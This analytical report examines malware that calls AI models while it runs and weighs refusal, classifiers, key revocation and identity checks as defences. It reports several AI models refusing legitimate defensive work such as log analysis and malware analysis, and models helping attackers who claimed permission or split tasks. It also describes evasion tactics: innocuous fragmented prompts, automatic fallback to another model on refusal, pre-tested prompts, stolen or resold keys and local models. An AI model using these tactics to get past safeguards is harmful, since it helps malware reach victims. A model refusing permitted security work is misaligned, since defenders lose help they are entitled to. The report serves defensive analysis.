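#### When Unit 42 looked

The records from customers' computers cover December 2024 to June 2025, so they were at least 14 months old when the study came out. Google identified PROMPTFLUX and PROMPTSTEAL in June 2025, the final month of that period. HONESTCUE, PROMPTSPY and CLOSEDQUORUM were discovered later, so a search of these records was very unlikely to find them, however widely they had spread by August 2026.

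The method also misses programs that change from copy to copy, because Unit 42 searched for 405 specific hashes. A working version of PROMPTFLUX would rewrite itself every hour, so a search for the hash of one copy would miss nearly all the others.

#### What "all detected" means

Unit 42 started with a list of known files, so the perfect detection record doesn't show whether the products would catch malware that nobody had identified.

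Twelve samples is also a small number, and eight of them are variants of the same ransomware, so the test covers only five families, all of which were caught. A product that missed one family in five on average would still catch five in a row about a third of the time (0.8⁵ ≈ 0.33), so the result is compatible with either excellent or fairly mediocre protection.

The Recipe Lister case shows how a security product detected a conventional backdoor with an AI-themed disguise. The file's digital signature looked valid, so the product did not flag it at first. Behavioral analysis then found that the signer was unusual for the organization and that the file's contents looked compressed or encrypted. After a cloud sandbox analysis confirmed that the file was malicious, the product blocked it. Unit 42 reports that the file appeared at more than 50 organizations but never ran successfully on a protected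 machine.

The study does support the conclusion that counting samples in public collections greatly overstates the danger of malware that calls models. Many of the files that Unit 42 examined were demonstrations aimed at the author's own computer or at private test networks. Some ransomware demanded payment to a Bitcoin address from which nobody can recover the money. Other samples came from companies testing their own defenses, which uploaded the same file several times during office hours.

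### What security companies can see

Each company looks for this malware in the places it has access to. Google runs Gemini and owns VirusTotal, so it is well placed to find programs that contact Gemini and end up on VirusTotal. The search that found PROMPTFLUX would have missed it if the program had called Claude instead. Four of the programs in the table, including CLOSEDQUORUM, can use Gemini, but this is weak evidence that attackers prefer it.

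VirusTotal also gives a distorted picture of who is building malware. Researchers upload samples, and so do developers who want to check whether antivirus products detect their work. PROMPTFLUX's developer seems to have done this repeatedly, according to Axios. Careful attackers have good reason to avoid VirusTotal because security companies search the uploads. Public collections therefore probably contain too many experiments and too few of the programs that skilled attackers rely on. PROMPTSTEAL, the best-documented real case, became public through a national response team handling attacks on its own country.

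The number of samples is a poor measure of the number of victims. Recipe Lister was a single file found at more than 50 organizations, while HONESTCUE had many samples but only one known uploader.

Malware samples do not capture every attack that uses AI models. Google's updates from September 2026 onward concentrate on AI agents that attackers run themselves. ITPro's *We can assume that all threat actors are using AI* reports one case in which attackers used agents to compromise a cloud resource, then plan, build and carry out a mass theft of passwords and keys in under six hours. The November edition of Google's *GTIG AI Threat Tracker* (2026) describes a growing move from basic prompting to frameworks that coordinate several agents. These agents run on the attacker's own systems. If the trend continues, counts of run-time malware could stay low while attacks that depend on models become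 much more common.

### What security companies have to sell

Companies get attention for discovering something new, which encourages them to claim to be first. Recorded Future counted four "first-ever" announcements between July and November 2025, concerning MalTerminal, PROMPTSTEAL, PromptLock and the espionage campaign that used Claude Code. Other researchers criticized many of these claims as academic, experimental or underwhelming. In 2026 ESET announced the first Android malware to use generative AI while it runs, and Talos also claimed a first, for CLOSEDQUORUM. A claim to be first can be accurate even if the program has no known victims.

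According to NYU Tandon's *Google Uncovers Malware Using LLMs to Operate and Evade Detection*, ESET initially mistook PromptLock, a university prototype, for an active threat. Six months later, ESET's report on PROMPTSPY still called PromptLock "the first known case of AI-driven ransomware" without mentioning that it came from a university.

Palo Alto Networks benefits from its study's conclusion that defenses of the kind it sells already work, and the study closes by recommending its products. Google benefits instead from warnings about new attacks. Google's *The era of autonomous attacks has arrived* (2026) pairs such a warning with a promotion for Google AI Threat Defense, which uses Gemini. Recorded Future sells threat intelligence that helps customers tell real dangers from hype. These incentives don't make the companies' technical findings false, and the companies often publish the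 details that allow others to question their conclusions.

In a 2025 report, Google said that attackers were "deploying novel AI-enabled malware in active operations" and listed five programs as support. Google had seen only two of them, PROMPTSTEAL and QUIETVAULT, in operations and also described them as querying a model. It marks PROMPTFLUX and PromptLock as experimental. It had seen the fifth, FRUITSHELL, in operations, but that program contains prompts intended to confuse security tools that use AI, and Google doesn't describe it as querying a model.

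## Refusal when the request comes from a program

Refusal can stop a malicious program only if the model, or a filter working alongside it, detects something wrong with the request. This is often difficult because the program needs to send the model only one small question.

### How models and classifiers screen a request

Developers teach refusal after a model has learned to generate text. They train it on harmful requests paired with refusals, or they score its answers and adjust its weights so that high-scoring answers become more likely. *Defensive Refusal Bias* (Campbell, Kale and colleagues, 2026) mentions two common methods: reinforcement learning from human feedback, in which the scores come from people's judgments, and Constitutional AI, in which a model judges answers against written principles. Under both methods, the model acquires a tendency to decline text that resembles the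 harmful examples, not a list of banned topics to look up. It can therefore decline an innocent request with similar wording and answer a harmful one that looks unfamiliar.

Many providers also run classifiers, separate systems that sort text into allowed and disallowed. An input classifier checks the request, and an output classifier checks the answer and can stop it before it reaches the customer. Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 has extra safeguards of this kind for hacking-related requests. According to SC Media, the first stage screens the model's internal activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, and the second stage uses a classifier. The system then blocks a suspicious request or passes it to a less capable model, Claude Opus 4.8.

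Anthropic found that with these safeguards on, Fable 5 did about as well as Opus 4.8 on tests of hacking skill. The safeguards therefore keep attackers from using Fable 5's extra hacking ability, but a program that requests a command for listing files doesn't need that ability.

These safeguards can examine the prompt in an automated request, any earlier messages the program sends with it, and the tools the program declares. An output classifier can also examine the command the model generates. None of them can inspect the program that sent the request, the email that delivered the program, or the server that will receive the results. A malware author also decides in advance exactly which words the model will receive, whereas people who type to a chatbot often reveal more than they meant to over a long conversation.

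### Why a small request looks like ordinary administration

Anthropic has published the four categories that Fable 5's classifiers use. The first, prohibited use, includes developing malware and moving stolen data off its owner's machines. The second and third are high-risk and low-risk "dual use", which cover activities that both attackers and defenders carry out. The fourth, benign use, includes general IT administration, and Anthropic doesn't intend the classifiers to block it.

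PROMPTSTEAL, which used a different company's model, shows why a single request is hard to sort this way. Collecting system details and copying documents between folders are ordinary administration if the request doesn't mention an attack. Sending the documents to the attacker would be a prohibited use, but PROMPTSTEAL's own code does that, so the model never receives a request about it.

HONESTCUE sends a slightly more suspicious prompt, for a short program that downloads a file and runs it, though software updaters do the same. Google judged that the prompt isn't malicious in itself and would be unlikely to look malicious when seen apart from the malware.

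A provider could respond by blocking more borderline requests. Anthropic already does this to some extent. It calls the probably harmless requests that it blocks a "safety margin", and it made this margin wider for Fable 5 than for earlier models. But malicious requests are presumably a tiny share of all requests for routine commands. Suppose that one in 10,000 comes from malware, and that a classifier blocks 90% of the malicious requests and only 1% of the harmless ones. It would then block about 110 harmless requests for every malicious one. These numbers are invented, but any classifier that judges very common requests by their text will face this problem.

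Other jobs are harder to disguise. PROMPTFLUX needs code that antivirus software won't recognize, and its prompt has to make that clear for the model to produce it. CLOSEDQUORUM has models choose among a malicious program's possible next steps. In general, an attacker who leaves more of the judgment to a model has to tell it more about the attack, which gives the safeguards more information for recognizing it. PROMPTSTEAL's simple commands need almost no explanation, so refusal is weakest against this program, which is one of only two with strong evidence of use in real attacks.

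### How refusals add up

Even an unreliable safeguard might stop an attack that has to get past it several times. Suppose a program needs *k* answers, and the model refuses each request with probability *r*. If the refusals are independent, meaning that one refusal doesn't change the chance of another, the program gets all *k* answers with probability (1 − *r*)^*k*. If *r* is 30% and *k* is 5, this probability is 0.7⁵, or about 17%.

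The attacker can improve these odds by adding models. If the program tries three models in turn, it fails at a step only when all three refuse. The chance of that is 0.3³, or 2.7%, so the program completes all five steps with probability (1 − 0.3³)⁵, or about 87%.

| Answers needed | One model | Three models, tried in turn |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 70% | 97% |
| 5 | 17% | 87% |
| 10 | 3% | 76% |

To bring the five-step program's success rate back down to 17%, each of the three models would have to refuse about 67% of its requests instead of 30%.

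### Where the formula breaks down

Real refusals are not independent. Suppose a model refuses every request from 30% of malicious programs and none from the rest, perhaps because some authors write more innocent-looking prompts than others. Its average refusal rate is still 30%, but 70% of the programs get all five answers, compared with 17% if refusals were independent.

Dependence between models has the opposite effect. If three models refuse exactly the same requests, the second and third are useless as backups, and the program's chance falls from 87% back to 17%. The real figure is probably somewhere in between. Campbell and colleagues looked at the ten prompts most similar to each prompt in their data. Models had refused 32.7% of these similar prompts when the original was refused, and 12.3% when it was answered. But overall refusal rates differed a good deal between models, so an attacker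 may gain something by switching.

Attackers can also test their prompts before releasing the malware, rewrite any that the model refuses, and keep the versions that work. The refusal rate for prompts in finished malware could therefore be close to zero, even if models refuse most first drafts.

That advantage may not last. Google reports that it uses what it learns from misuse of Gemini to improve its classifiers and the model. A malicious program with a fixed prompt can't reword it, so an update that causes the model to refuse that prompt could disable every copy that relies on it. This would work only if the provider found the prompt and the malware had no other way to get the answer and no substitute for it.

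#### An experiment with ransomware

PromptLock, the New York University prototype, offers rare evidence about refusals during a complete attack. In *Ransomware 3.0*, Raz, Udeshi and colleagues (2025) tested the design on a personal computer, a company server and an industrial controller, using two open-weight models from OpenAI. They divided the attack into small tasks and worded each request to look legitimate. They used no special jailbreaking techniques and never gave the models a description of the whole attack.

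The smaller model, GPT-OSS-20B, refused nothing. The larger one, GPT-OSS-120B, refused requests for three of the tasks:

| Task | Share of requests that GPT-OSS-120B refused | Effect on the attack |
|---|---|---|
| Read out the contents of sensitive files | 68% to 86%, depending on the machine | The ransom note lacked personal details |
| Erase files (controller only) | 12% | None: the model complied when asked again |
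| Write the ransom note | 0% to 20% | None: the model complied when asked again |

The formula would be badly wrong for the company server, where the program read the files in only 10% of runs with the larger model but encrypted files in 90%. The model's refusals to help read the files didn't prevent encryption, because the program already had a list of file names from an earlier step and could encrypt the files without knowing what they contained.

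Asking again worked for some tasks and not for others. When the model refused to erase files or write a note, the program automatically repeated its demand for output, and the model eventually complied every time. In a run that Raz and colleagues examined closely, the model kept refusing repeated requests to read the files. A single value of *r* therefore can't represent the chance of success on a second try.

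The prototype also had built-in upload code, which it used if the model's script for uploading stolen files failed. A program with a stored substitute for every answer would finish whatever the refusal rate. If it had substitutes for four answers out of five, it would have a 70% chance of finishing at a refusal rate of 30%. *k* should therefore count only the answers that the attack can't replace, and for much of the malware found so far that number may be zero or one.

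These results come from two models released in 2025. Raz and colleagues avoided hosted models partly because providers block requests related to ransomware and may revoke the API key or suspend the account, so their experiment doesn't show how often a hosted model would refuse the same requests.

### VOLTA's backup models

VOLTA is built to switch models when one refuses. It sends its requests through OpenRouter, a service that gives customers access to many companies' models, and tries Claude Opus 4.6 first. Fetterman, whose analysis Talos published in October 2026, found that the program checks each reply for phrases such as "I can't". If it finds one, it tries Kimi K2, from the Chinese company Moonshot AI, and then Google's Gemini 2.5 Flash.

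VOLTA needs a usable answer from only one of its three models. If each model refused 30% of such requests independently, VOLTA would get one 97% of the time. But its prompt asks for a "target assessment" of a named victim, including what the victim's assets are worth to a thief, and all three models could well refuse that for the same reason. Fetterman doesn't report how any of them responded. The backup models show that VOLTA's author expected refusals, perhaps after running into some during testing, but they don't show how often refusals happen.

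The check for refusals is crude. If a model returned a vague, useless profile that contained none of the listed phrases, the profile would pass the check and reach the attacker.

Even three refusals would do little for the victim, because the AI step is optional and runs only after the theft. Without it, the attacker would have to work out which victims are worth pursuing. If there are thousands, that could take so long that the attacker never gets to some of them.

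A request like this may also fall outside the scope of a classifier built to detect hacking. Anthropic lists general financial crime and cryptocurrency wallet theft as out of scope for Fable 5's cyber classifiers, although it uses separate classifiers for some topics on that list.

### Evidence from attackers' prompt logs

There is much more evidence about how models respond to attackers who type their own requests. In August 2026, Cisco Talos published a study of the prompt logs that coding assistants such as Claude Code and Cursor leave on users' computers. The logs came from people writing malicious tools, running criminal operations or looking for vulnerabilities. Some of the last group were probably legitimate researchers.

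Talos concluded that the models' safeguards gave little protection, and it found no sophisticated tricks for bypassing them. Attackers often got help just by claiming that they owned the equipment or had permission to test it. Others divided a harmful project into smaller tasks. The developers of Hephaestus, an automated hacking framework, spread each operation across more than a dozen specialized AI agents, none of which was given the full objective. Talos found successful break-ins, mainly in Southeast Asia, and little or no sign that the models had resisted.

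Models did refuse in several other cases, with mixed results:

- One person was building a tool to knock websites offline with a flood of traffic, and seemed to control nearly 2,000 hijacked Android TVs. The model began to object repeatedly, but only after it had supplied a working version.
- A Spanish-speaking attacker met refusals while trying to break into apps on the messaging service Telegram, then switched to a model without such restrictions and carried on.
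- Other users asked for help testing a company's systems, and the model demanded proof of authorization. In some of these sessions, repeating that the work was part of a "bug bounty", a program that pays people for reporting flaws, was enough to change its answer.

Talos doesn't give a refusal rate, and a reliable one couldn't be estimated from the logs it collected. The logs come from people careless enough to leave them behind, and anyone who gave up after an early refusal would have left little to find.

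Campbell and colleagues, by contrast, found that claims of permission made models more likely to refuse. Models refused 21.8% of the requests in which users said they were authorized and 11.6% of the rest. When the researchers removed the claims from the first group, the refusal rate fell to 13.7%. Their data consist of single requests to models from 2024, while Talos's attackers could argue with newer models at length. Talos also had no comparison group, so some of its attackers might have succeeded without the claim.

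#### What carries over to malware

The finding about divided tasks applies most directly to malware that calls a model. Talos attributes Hephaestus's success to safeguards assessing each request separately, and this malware also sends an attack in separate fragments. The finding about switching models applies too, since VOLTA automatically switches models, as the Telegram attacker did by hand.

Persuasion is harder for malware than for the attackers in the logs, who could read an objection and respond to it. Most of the malware found so far sends prompts that its author wrote beforehand, though the author can still argue with the model during development and store whichever wording worked.

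Late objections, like those to the traffic-flooding tool, could do more against malware that still needs the model's answers.

### Measured refusal rates

AI companies test refusals before releasing a model and publish the results in documents called system cards. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1, two versions of one model with different safeguards, reports tests of malicious use of coding agents and of agents that operate a computer. Mythos 5.1 refused malicious requests about as often as other recent Claude models. It was also somewhat more willing than Claude Opus 5 to accept claims of authorization it couldn't verify, which matters given the prompt logs.

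Refusal rates can change quickly from one model to the next. In June 2026, Anthropic reported that Claude Sonnet 5 refused malicious requests in Claude Code much more reliably than its predecessor, Sonnet 4.6, but also refused legitimate requests more often.

None of these evaluations measures run-time use separately. Tests of malicious coding requests measure whether a model refuses when the request or the surrounding work reveals the harm. A program on an infected machine may send a request that doesn't reveal the harm, so a high score on these tests can't be used as *r* in the formula. The ransomware experiment comes closest to a direct measurement, but it covers only one prototype and two open-weight models, and people who have the weights can remove refusal altogether.

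The missing test would not be hard to design. Researchers could repeatedly send current models the prompts found in real malware, mixed with similar requests from administrators so that a model could not get a perfect score by refusing everything. They could then record how often the models refuse each kind of request, and whether the malware could have continued after a refusal.

This already happens by accident, on a small scale, when malware runs. One example is the log from Unit 42's GPT-4 dropper, though a single log shows only that a model answered on that occasion. Hijacked coding assistants have also left records of refusals, in attacks that used the victim's own software.

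### The cost to defenders

Stricter refusal hinders investigators, because their requests often resemble an attacker's. Campbell and colleagues tested Claude 3.5 Sonnet, GPT-4o and Llama 3.3 on 2,390 legitimate requests from a US competition in which student teams defend live computer systems against professional attackers. Overall, the models refused 12.2% of the requests.

The refusal rate depended heavily on the task. The models refused 43.8% of requests about making systems more secure and 34.3% of requests to analyze malware, but none about reading logs. They refused 30.5% of requests containing words such as "exploit" or "payload", compared with 11.2% of the others. These figures include vague answers that avoided practical details, so outright refusals were less common. All three models date from 2024.

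A test from August 2026 suggests the problem can be worse with newer models. Cisco Talos gave models about 80,000 simulated log records and asked them to use common investigative techniques to judge whether the data were real. Anthropic's safeguards blocked 21 of 31 attempts with Fable, and Talos dropped the model from the study. Anthropic lists log analysis as a benign use, so these blocks were mistakes by its own standard. OpenAI's GPT-5.6 Sol completed every scheduled round of the same task, with retries allowed, so the disruption varies greatly between models.

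A person can reword a refused request or do the work by hand, but an automated investigation has fewer ways to recover. Bianco (2026) warns in *Sorry, I can’t help with that* that a refusal can slow or stop an investigation until somebody steps in, and that the delay may give an intruder time to finish. Luta Security also argues that overly sensitive safeguards hold defenders back, and calls for wide access to the best models.

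In another article, Cisco Talos calls this problem the "safety penalty" and uses Hugging Face's investigation of its July 2026 break-in as the main example. Hugging Face could switch to an open-weight model quickly because hosting such models is its business. Most organizations can't, so Talos suggests that they prepare a system that detects refusals and sends the refused requests to a model they control. VOLTA handles refusals similarly.

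#### Verified access

Providers can avoid refusing some legitimate security work by checking who is asking. Anthropic offered Claude Mythos 5, the same underlying model as Fable 5 with some safeguards removed, to a small group of defenders and companies that run important infrastructure. Checking identity makes sense when the text of a request reveals little about its purpose, because a provider can refuse doubtful requests from unverified users and still answer them for a verified security team.

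Verification has not solved the problem yet. Talos ran its log test from an account in Anthropic's Cyber Verification Program, which relaxes some safeguards for security professionals, and Fable still failed on most attempts. Results may be better now, since Anthropic's September system card reports that Fable 5.1 blocks fewer legitimate requests than Fable 5 did at launch, though its safeguards still trigger more easily than those of Opus 5.

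Relaxed safeguards also make a verified customer's account more valuable to a thief, because malware using a stolen key from that account could get answers that the same model would refuse to give other customers.

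## Blocking accounts, keys and access

A provider can cut off a malicious program even if the model answers every request the program sends. The provider only has to learn that an account is part of an attack, which doesn't require judging each request by its text. That information can come from outside the company. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence* page lists intelligence partners and public information as sources, along with the company's own detection tools and enforcement staff. Outside help is especially useful against malware because an analyst with one captured copy can examine the whole program, while the provider sees only its requests.

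### What a provider can do

The most direct measure is to revoke the API key. The provider's servers check the key before they run the model, so every later request with that key gets an error. This requires no access to the victims' machines, and it also affects copies of the malware that nobody has found yet.

PROMPTFLUX would have been especially vulnerable to having its API key blocked. According to Google, one version was meant to rewrite itself every hour, and its prompt told Gemini to keep the same key in each new copy. The copies would have looked different to antivirus software, but Google could have stopped them all from rewriting themselves by disabling that key.

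An AI company cannot disable malware that a model only helped to write, such as FunkSec's ransomware, by blocking access to the model. Seizing a command server can disable conventional malware, but this usually requires the cooperation of whoever hosts the server.

Closing the account also disables its other keys and stops the customer from creating new ones. Rate limits, which cap requests per minute, are milder and do less against malware. If 1,000 infected machines each made one request an hour, the account would receive about 17 requests a minute, which is ordinary for a business. *Cybercriminals hijack LLM access, racking up bills* (Sugue, 2026) describes attackers who used stolen model access to make more than 500,000 requests in under eight hours, or over 1,000 a minute. A rate limit could slow that kind of theft without affecting the malware.

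Providers can also link requests from different victims. PROMPTSTEAL sends fixed prompts, so a provider with one copy of the malware could search its records for the same text and find other accounts that sent it. An account used from hundreds of unrelated networks might also deserve attention, though a popular phone app can produce the same pattern.

These searches reduce customers' privacy because the provider has to store their prompts. The law firm Mishcon de Reya notes that Anthropic now requires 30 days of data retention for requests to its Fable model so that it can detect misuse. Records of malware's requests can also contain private information about victims. PROMPTSPY, for example, sends a description of everything on the phone's screen. Keeping those requests might help a provider trace and warn victims, but it also creates another copy of their data.

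### What the malware loses

The benefit of revoking a key depends on what the malware can still do without a model. The effects below follow from researchers' descriptions of the programs and assume that the provider revokes one key.

| Program | Likely effect |
|---|---|
| PROMPTSTEAL | Gets no commands for collecting documents |
| HONESTCUE | Gets no code for downloading the next piece of malware |
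| PROMPTFLUX | Stops rewriting itself, but could still copy itself to USB drives |
| PROMPTSPY | Loses help with locking itself in place, but the attacker can still control the phone |
| CLOSEDQUORUM | Continues with the remaining providers |
| VOLTA | Has already stolen the data, but can't rank the victim's assets |
| Unit 42's GPT-3.5 infostealer | Steals the data anyway |

Google found that PROMPTSPY's operators can send new Gemini keys to infected phones through their command server, so they can replace a blocked key without reinstalling the malware. Defenders would have to block that server too.

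### What enforcement has achieved

Google announced in November 2025 that it had disabled the accounts and other assets behind PROMPTFLUX. Google DeepMind also used findings about the malware to strengthen Gemini and its classifiers. Google says these changes let Gemini refuse to help with such attacks, but it doesn't report how often Gemini refused PROMPTFLUX's prompts before and after them.

The improvements could have reached existing copies of the malware. PROMPTFLUX requested the latest stable release of a Gemini model so that it would keep working when Google retired an older one. Its requests would therefore have gone to any safer release under the same name.

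Google's action cut off a developer who was still testing PROMPTFLUX. The malware couldn't yet compromise anyone's device, so the action had no measurable effect on victims. The action also didn't deter other developers from using Gemini, as the later discoveries of HONESTCUE and PROMPTSPY show.

Anthropic's enforcement figures are larger but less specific. Anthropic studied 832 accounts it had banned for cyber misuse between March 2025 and March 2026. It had found the accounts through automated safeguards and its own investigations, and it used the analysis to update its classifiers. The total covers all kinds of cyber misuse, so it can't show how often Anthropic has stopped malware that calls a model.

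Anthropic's *Detecting and countering misuse of AI* (2026) covers operations the company disrupted between December 2025 and August 2026. Anthropic banned the accounts in each case, according to The Next Web's *Anthropic details how Claude was misused for surveillance and weapons*. One operation was a Russian-aligned espionage campaign against more than 20 organizations, CyberScoop reports. A ban ends the use of those accounts, but it doesn't undo earlier thefts or stop the attackers from continuing with another company's model.

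OpenAI disabled the account used by the SesameOp malware and a second account that it linked to an attacker Unit 42 had investigated. Disabling the SesameOp account was the clearer success because the malware depended on it for orders, but neither company has published how many machines this protected.

The response to PROMPTSTEAL is the least documented, although revoking a key could have mattered most in that case. Google doesn't report whether Hugging Face revoked the keys the malware used, which were probably stolen.

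### How long revocation takes

The delay between the first misuse of a key and its revocation determines how many people revocation can protect. Suppose that a campaign infects machines at a steady rate over 30 days and that the malware can't work without a model. Revoking the key after two days would protect about 93% of the intended victims, while revoking it after three weeks would protect 30%. If the attacker instead emailed every target on the first morning, revoking the key after two days could be too late.

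METR (2026), a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, has published an unusually detailed account of a stolen API key. In March 2026 an attacker found an application that a METR researcher had put online. A flaw had silently disabled the login check, and the attacker got the key by prompting an AI agent running there to reveal it. Over the next three weeks, the attacker used about $600,000 worth of model access.

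METR says it didn't notice the misuse sooner because its staff were used to heavy usage and strange error messages, and its dashboard didn't show everyone when requests were hitting rate limits. The AI company had also given it free access, so there was no bill to draw attention to the misuse, and METR couldn't set a spending limit on that kind of key. METR eventually discovered the misuse itself, replaced the key and alerted the company.

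Other thefts have run up large charges faster. Maruccia, in *A stolen Gemini API key turned a $180 bill into $82,000*, reports that a three-person company in Mexico incurred the $82,000 in charges in two days. Muncaster (2026), in *LLMJacking is Costing Some Businesses Up to $1m*, quotes Google's finding that charges at some organizations reached $1 million before anyone revoked the access.

All of these are thefts of computing resources, in which a large bill may eventually alert the owner. Malware that needs only two short answers per victim would cost so little that the key's owner might never notice. For PROMPTFLUX, Google does not say when the first request was made or when it disabled the assets, so Google's response time is unknown.

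Automated enforcement could shorten the delay. Anthropic's *Threat Intelligence Report* (2025) includes a case that it calls the "auto-disruption" of a North Korean campaign to distribute malware. However, a mistaken automated ban can take down an ordinary customer's working product before anyone reviews the decision.

### Stolen keys

Revoking a stolen key usually cuts off its owner only temporarily. The owner can create a new key and update their software, while the copies of the malware still contain the old one. Recognizing the misuse is harder, because the account's payments and identity look normal.

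When malware uses AI tools on the victim's machine, as QUIETVAULT does, each copy relies on a different victim's account, so revoking a single key wouldn't disable them all.

Attackers have many ways to get keys. Google's investigators found that some came from public code repositories, where developers had left them by mistake. In March 2026, a criminal group claimed responsibility for compromising LiteLLM, a widely used program that connects software to several AI providers. Google warned that the compromise could expose many AI keys.

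Account owners can act in advance to limit the damage from a theft. Sugue reports that Google's advice includes restricting each key to particular models, setting spending caps and using login methods that resist phishing. A spending cap would have protected the Mexican company, but would do little against malware that makes a few cheap requests. Where a provider allows it, an owner could also restrict a key to known network addresses, which would block requests from infected machines elsewhere. That works for a company that sends all its requests through its own servers, but not for developers who work from many places.

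### Resold access

Malware authors can buy access to AI models instead of stealing keys themselves. Google Threat Intelligence Group's *The Rise of LLMJacking* (2026) describes an underground market in access to other people's AI accounts. Some sellers run gateways, which Google calls "LLM Mixers", that pool stolen keys and pass customers' requests to the models. One service charged about $60 a month for unlimited access to advanced models. A victim company incurred almost $1 million in costs.

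Other researchers have found the same trade. Techzine reports that Pillar Security's decoy systems recorded 35,000 attack sessions between December 2025 and January 2026, in a campaign to find exposed AI services and sell access to them. *Stolen AI API keys are paying for hackers' autonomous scans* (Pogorelec, 2026) reports that the security company Bitsight found that an automated hacking tool sold on criminal forums was using stolen keys.

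In November 2026, the UK's National Cyber Security Centre (NCSC) reported a marked rise in attacks using AI agents, and said attackers were combining hacking tools with cheap open models or "illegal API resellers" (quoted in Martin, 2026, *UK cyber agency seeing ‘marked rise’ in AI-driven attacks*). The NCSC was describing agents that attackers run themselves, but malware could use the same resellers.

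Reselling stolen access through a gateway weakens revocation because the malware would contain a gateway key, which the AI provider didn't issue and can't revoke. If the provider blocks one of the stolen keys behind the gateway, the seller can switch to another. Google saw one attacker repeatedly create and delete accounts inside a victim's cloud service to avoid its controls.

But malware that uses a gateway is less well disguised, because its requests go to the seller's address instead of a well-known AI company's. Defenders can block that address as they would a command server. Taking down the gateway would cut off all its customers.

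Google suggests that providers look for signs in network data that an account is relaying requests for many people. Legitimate companies also relay requests, for example when their customers use a chatbot through one server. A provider would therefore need to check such an account before closing it, or it could cut off thousands of innocent people.

#### Identity checks

Banning an account achieves little if the attacker can open another in minutes. Google saw a China-linked group try to use a public script that supposedly registers premium AI accounts automatically, gets past text-message verification and then cancels the accounts.

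Providers could demand stronger proof of who their customers are, such as an identity document or company records. That would make replacement accounts slower and more expensive to obtain, but ordinary users would also have to hand over sensitive documents, and people who don't have them could be excluded. It also wouldn't stop an attacker from using a stolen key, because the key's owner would already have been verified.

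Providers have so far concentrated extra checks on customers who want help with riskier security work. In April 2026 the UK government noted that OpenAI was expanding its program for such customers, Trusted Access for Cyber. This approach spares most people the extra checks, but it wouldn't affect PROMPTSTEAL, whose requests for routine commands don't need special access. To stop such malware through identity checks, a provider would have to check nearly everyone.

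### Routing services and backup providers

When VOLTA sends a request through the routing service OpenRouter, a developer such as Anthropic may see only that it came from OpenRouter. Blocking all of OpenRouter's traffic would also cut off its other customers.

The routing service is in a better position to act because it issued the customer's key, and revoking that key would cut VOLTA off from all three of its models at once. A routing service could also attach a stable code to each customer's requests, so that a developer could report a customer without learning their name. This would reduce customers' privacy, because developers could use the code to link everything a customer sends them.

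CLOSEDQUORUM is harder to cut off because it contacts up to four providers directly. Suppose each provider has a 50% chance of noticing the program during an attack, independently of the others. If each acts alone, the chance that all four cut it off is 0.5⁴, or about 6%. If any provider that notices warns the rest, and they all act, the chance rises to 1 − 0.5⁴, or about 94%. Real companies wouldn't notice independently or always act on a warning, but sharing information matters more when malware has several providers to fall back on.

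A provider would need to share something other providers can search for. The malware file is best, because it may contain all the keys. A provider that has seen only requests could share the prompts or network addresses, but the prompts might include victims' data and the addresses might belong to innocent customers. With CLOSEDQUORUM, whoever builds a copy adds the keys, so the file from one buyer's copy may not reveal the accounts another buyer's copy uses.

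The July 2026 break-in at Hugging Face, which OpenAI accidentally caused, shows why companies need to share information. According to *Now we have a timeline of the OpenAI accidental attack* (Willison, 2026), OpenAI learned that it was responsible only when it contacted Hugging Face to get its credentials revoked and found that this had already been done. Hugging Face could cut off access without knowing who was responsible, but OpenAI needed the contact to connect its own investigation with the attack.

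### Hosts of open-weight models

Google had developed Gemini and also ran it, so it could act against PROMPTFLUX by disabling the accounts, adjusting the classifiers and changing the model. With PROMPTSTEAL, these powers were divided between Hugging Face, whose service received the requests, and the Chinese company Alibaba, which had developed the Qwen model that answered them.

A company that hosts another company's model can revoke keys and search any requests it keeps, but it may not have the staff or data to retrain the model. The developer could release a safer version, but would not see the requests that showed what needed fixing. Hosts that offer hundreds of models may find it impractical to build separate safeguards for each.

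Hosts may also have less reason to screen requests strictly, because the same model is available elsewhere. A host that screens strictly may lose business without keeping the model from an attacker.

A company that only rents out computers sees even less. If an attacker installs Qwen on a rented server, the company's records may show heavy use of graphics chips but none of the prompts, and millions of legitimate jobs look the same. The company can shut the server down, but will probably need someone else to report the attack first.

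## Models that run on the victim's machine

A company that rents out a server can shut it down once somebody reports an attack, but there is no such company when the model runs on the victim's own machine. Malware can either bring a local model with it, as a file of weights and a program to run them, or use one that the victim already has.

Malware can use a model already on the victim's machine, such as an open-weight model run through Ollama or one built into the device, without needing an outside service. A coding assistant such as Claude Code also runs on the user's machine and can carry out commands there, but malware that uses it normally still depends on the provider, because the assistant sends its prompts to a model on the provider's servers.

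| Control | Malware brings a model | Malware borrows a local model | Malware borrows a coding assistant |
|---|---|---|---|
| Closing the account | No account exists | No account exists | Possible, but cuts off the victim |
| Provider's classifiers | None | None | Still check the text |
| Refusal | Only if the attacker picks a model that refuses | Depends on the installed model | Still applies |
| User approval | None | None: the malware runs the commands itself | Applies unless the malware switches it off |
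| Limits on which programs may call the model | None | Depends on the operating system and the model's software | Weak: the malware starts the assistant as the user would |

In all three cases, the operating system still controls which files the malware can open, and security software can still monitor what it does. An attacker who brings a model can remove its refusals beforehand, unless the developer has made the weights hard to alter.

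### How much memory a model needs

A model's weights take up roughly this much space:

memory in bytes = number of parameters × bits per parameter ÷ 8

Developers often store each of a model's parameters in 16 bits. Compressing them to 4 bits each, called quantization, shrinks the model to a quarter of the size but can make its answers worse.

| Parameters | At 16 bits | At 4 bits |
|---|---|---|
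| 20 million | 40 MB | 10 MB |
| 300 million | 600 MB | 150 MB |
| 1.5 billion | 3 GB | 0.75 GB |
| 8 billion | 16 GB | 4 GB |
| 20 billion | 40 GB | 10 GB |
| 120 billion | 240 GB | 60 GB |

The two models in New York University's Ransomware 3.0 experiment were already compressed. Raz and colleagues give their sizes as about 14 GB and 65 GB, which works out to 5.6 and 4.3 bits per parameter. A running model also needs memory for the text it is processing, and the victim's other programs need memory too.

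The victim machines in that experiment had little memory. The personal computer had 8 GB, and the company server and the industrial controller had 4 GB each. Neither model would have fitted in any machine's memory, and the larger one would not have fitted on the disk of the personal computer or the server. An 8-billion-parameter model at 4 bits would take half the personal computer's memory and all of the controller's. At 4 bits, models with 1.5 billion parameters or fewer would fit comfortably on all three machines. Many real computers have more memory, especially those of programmers and gamers.

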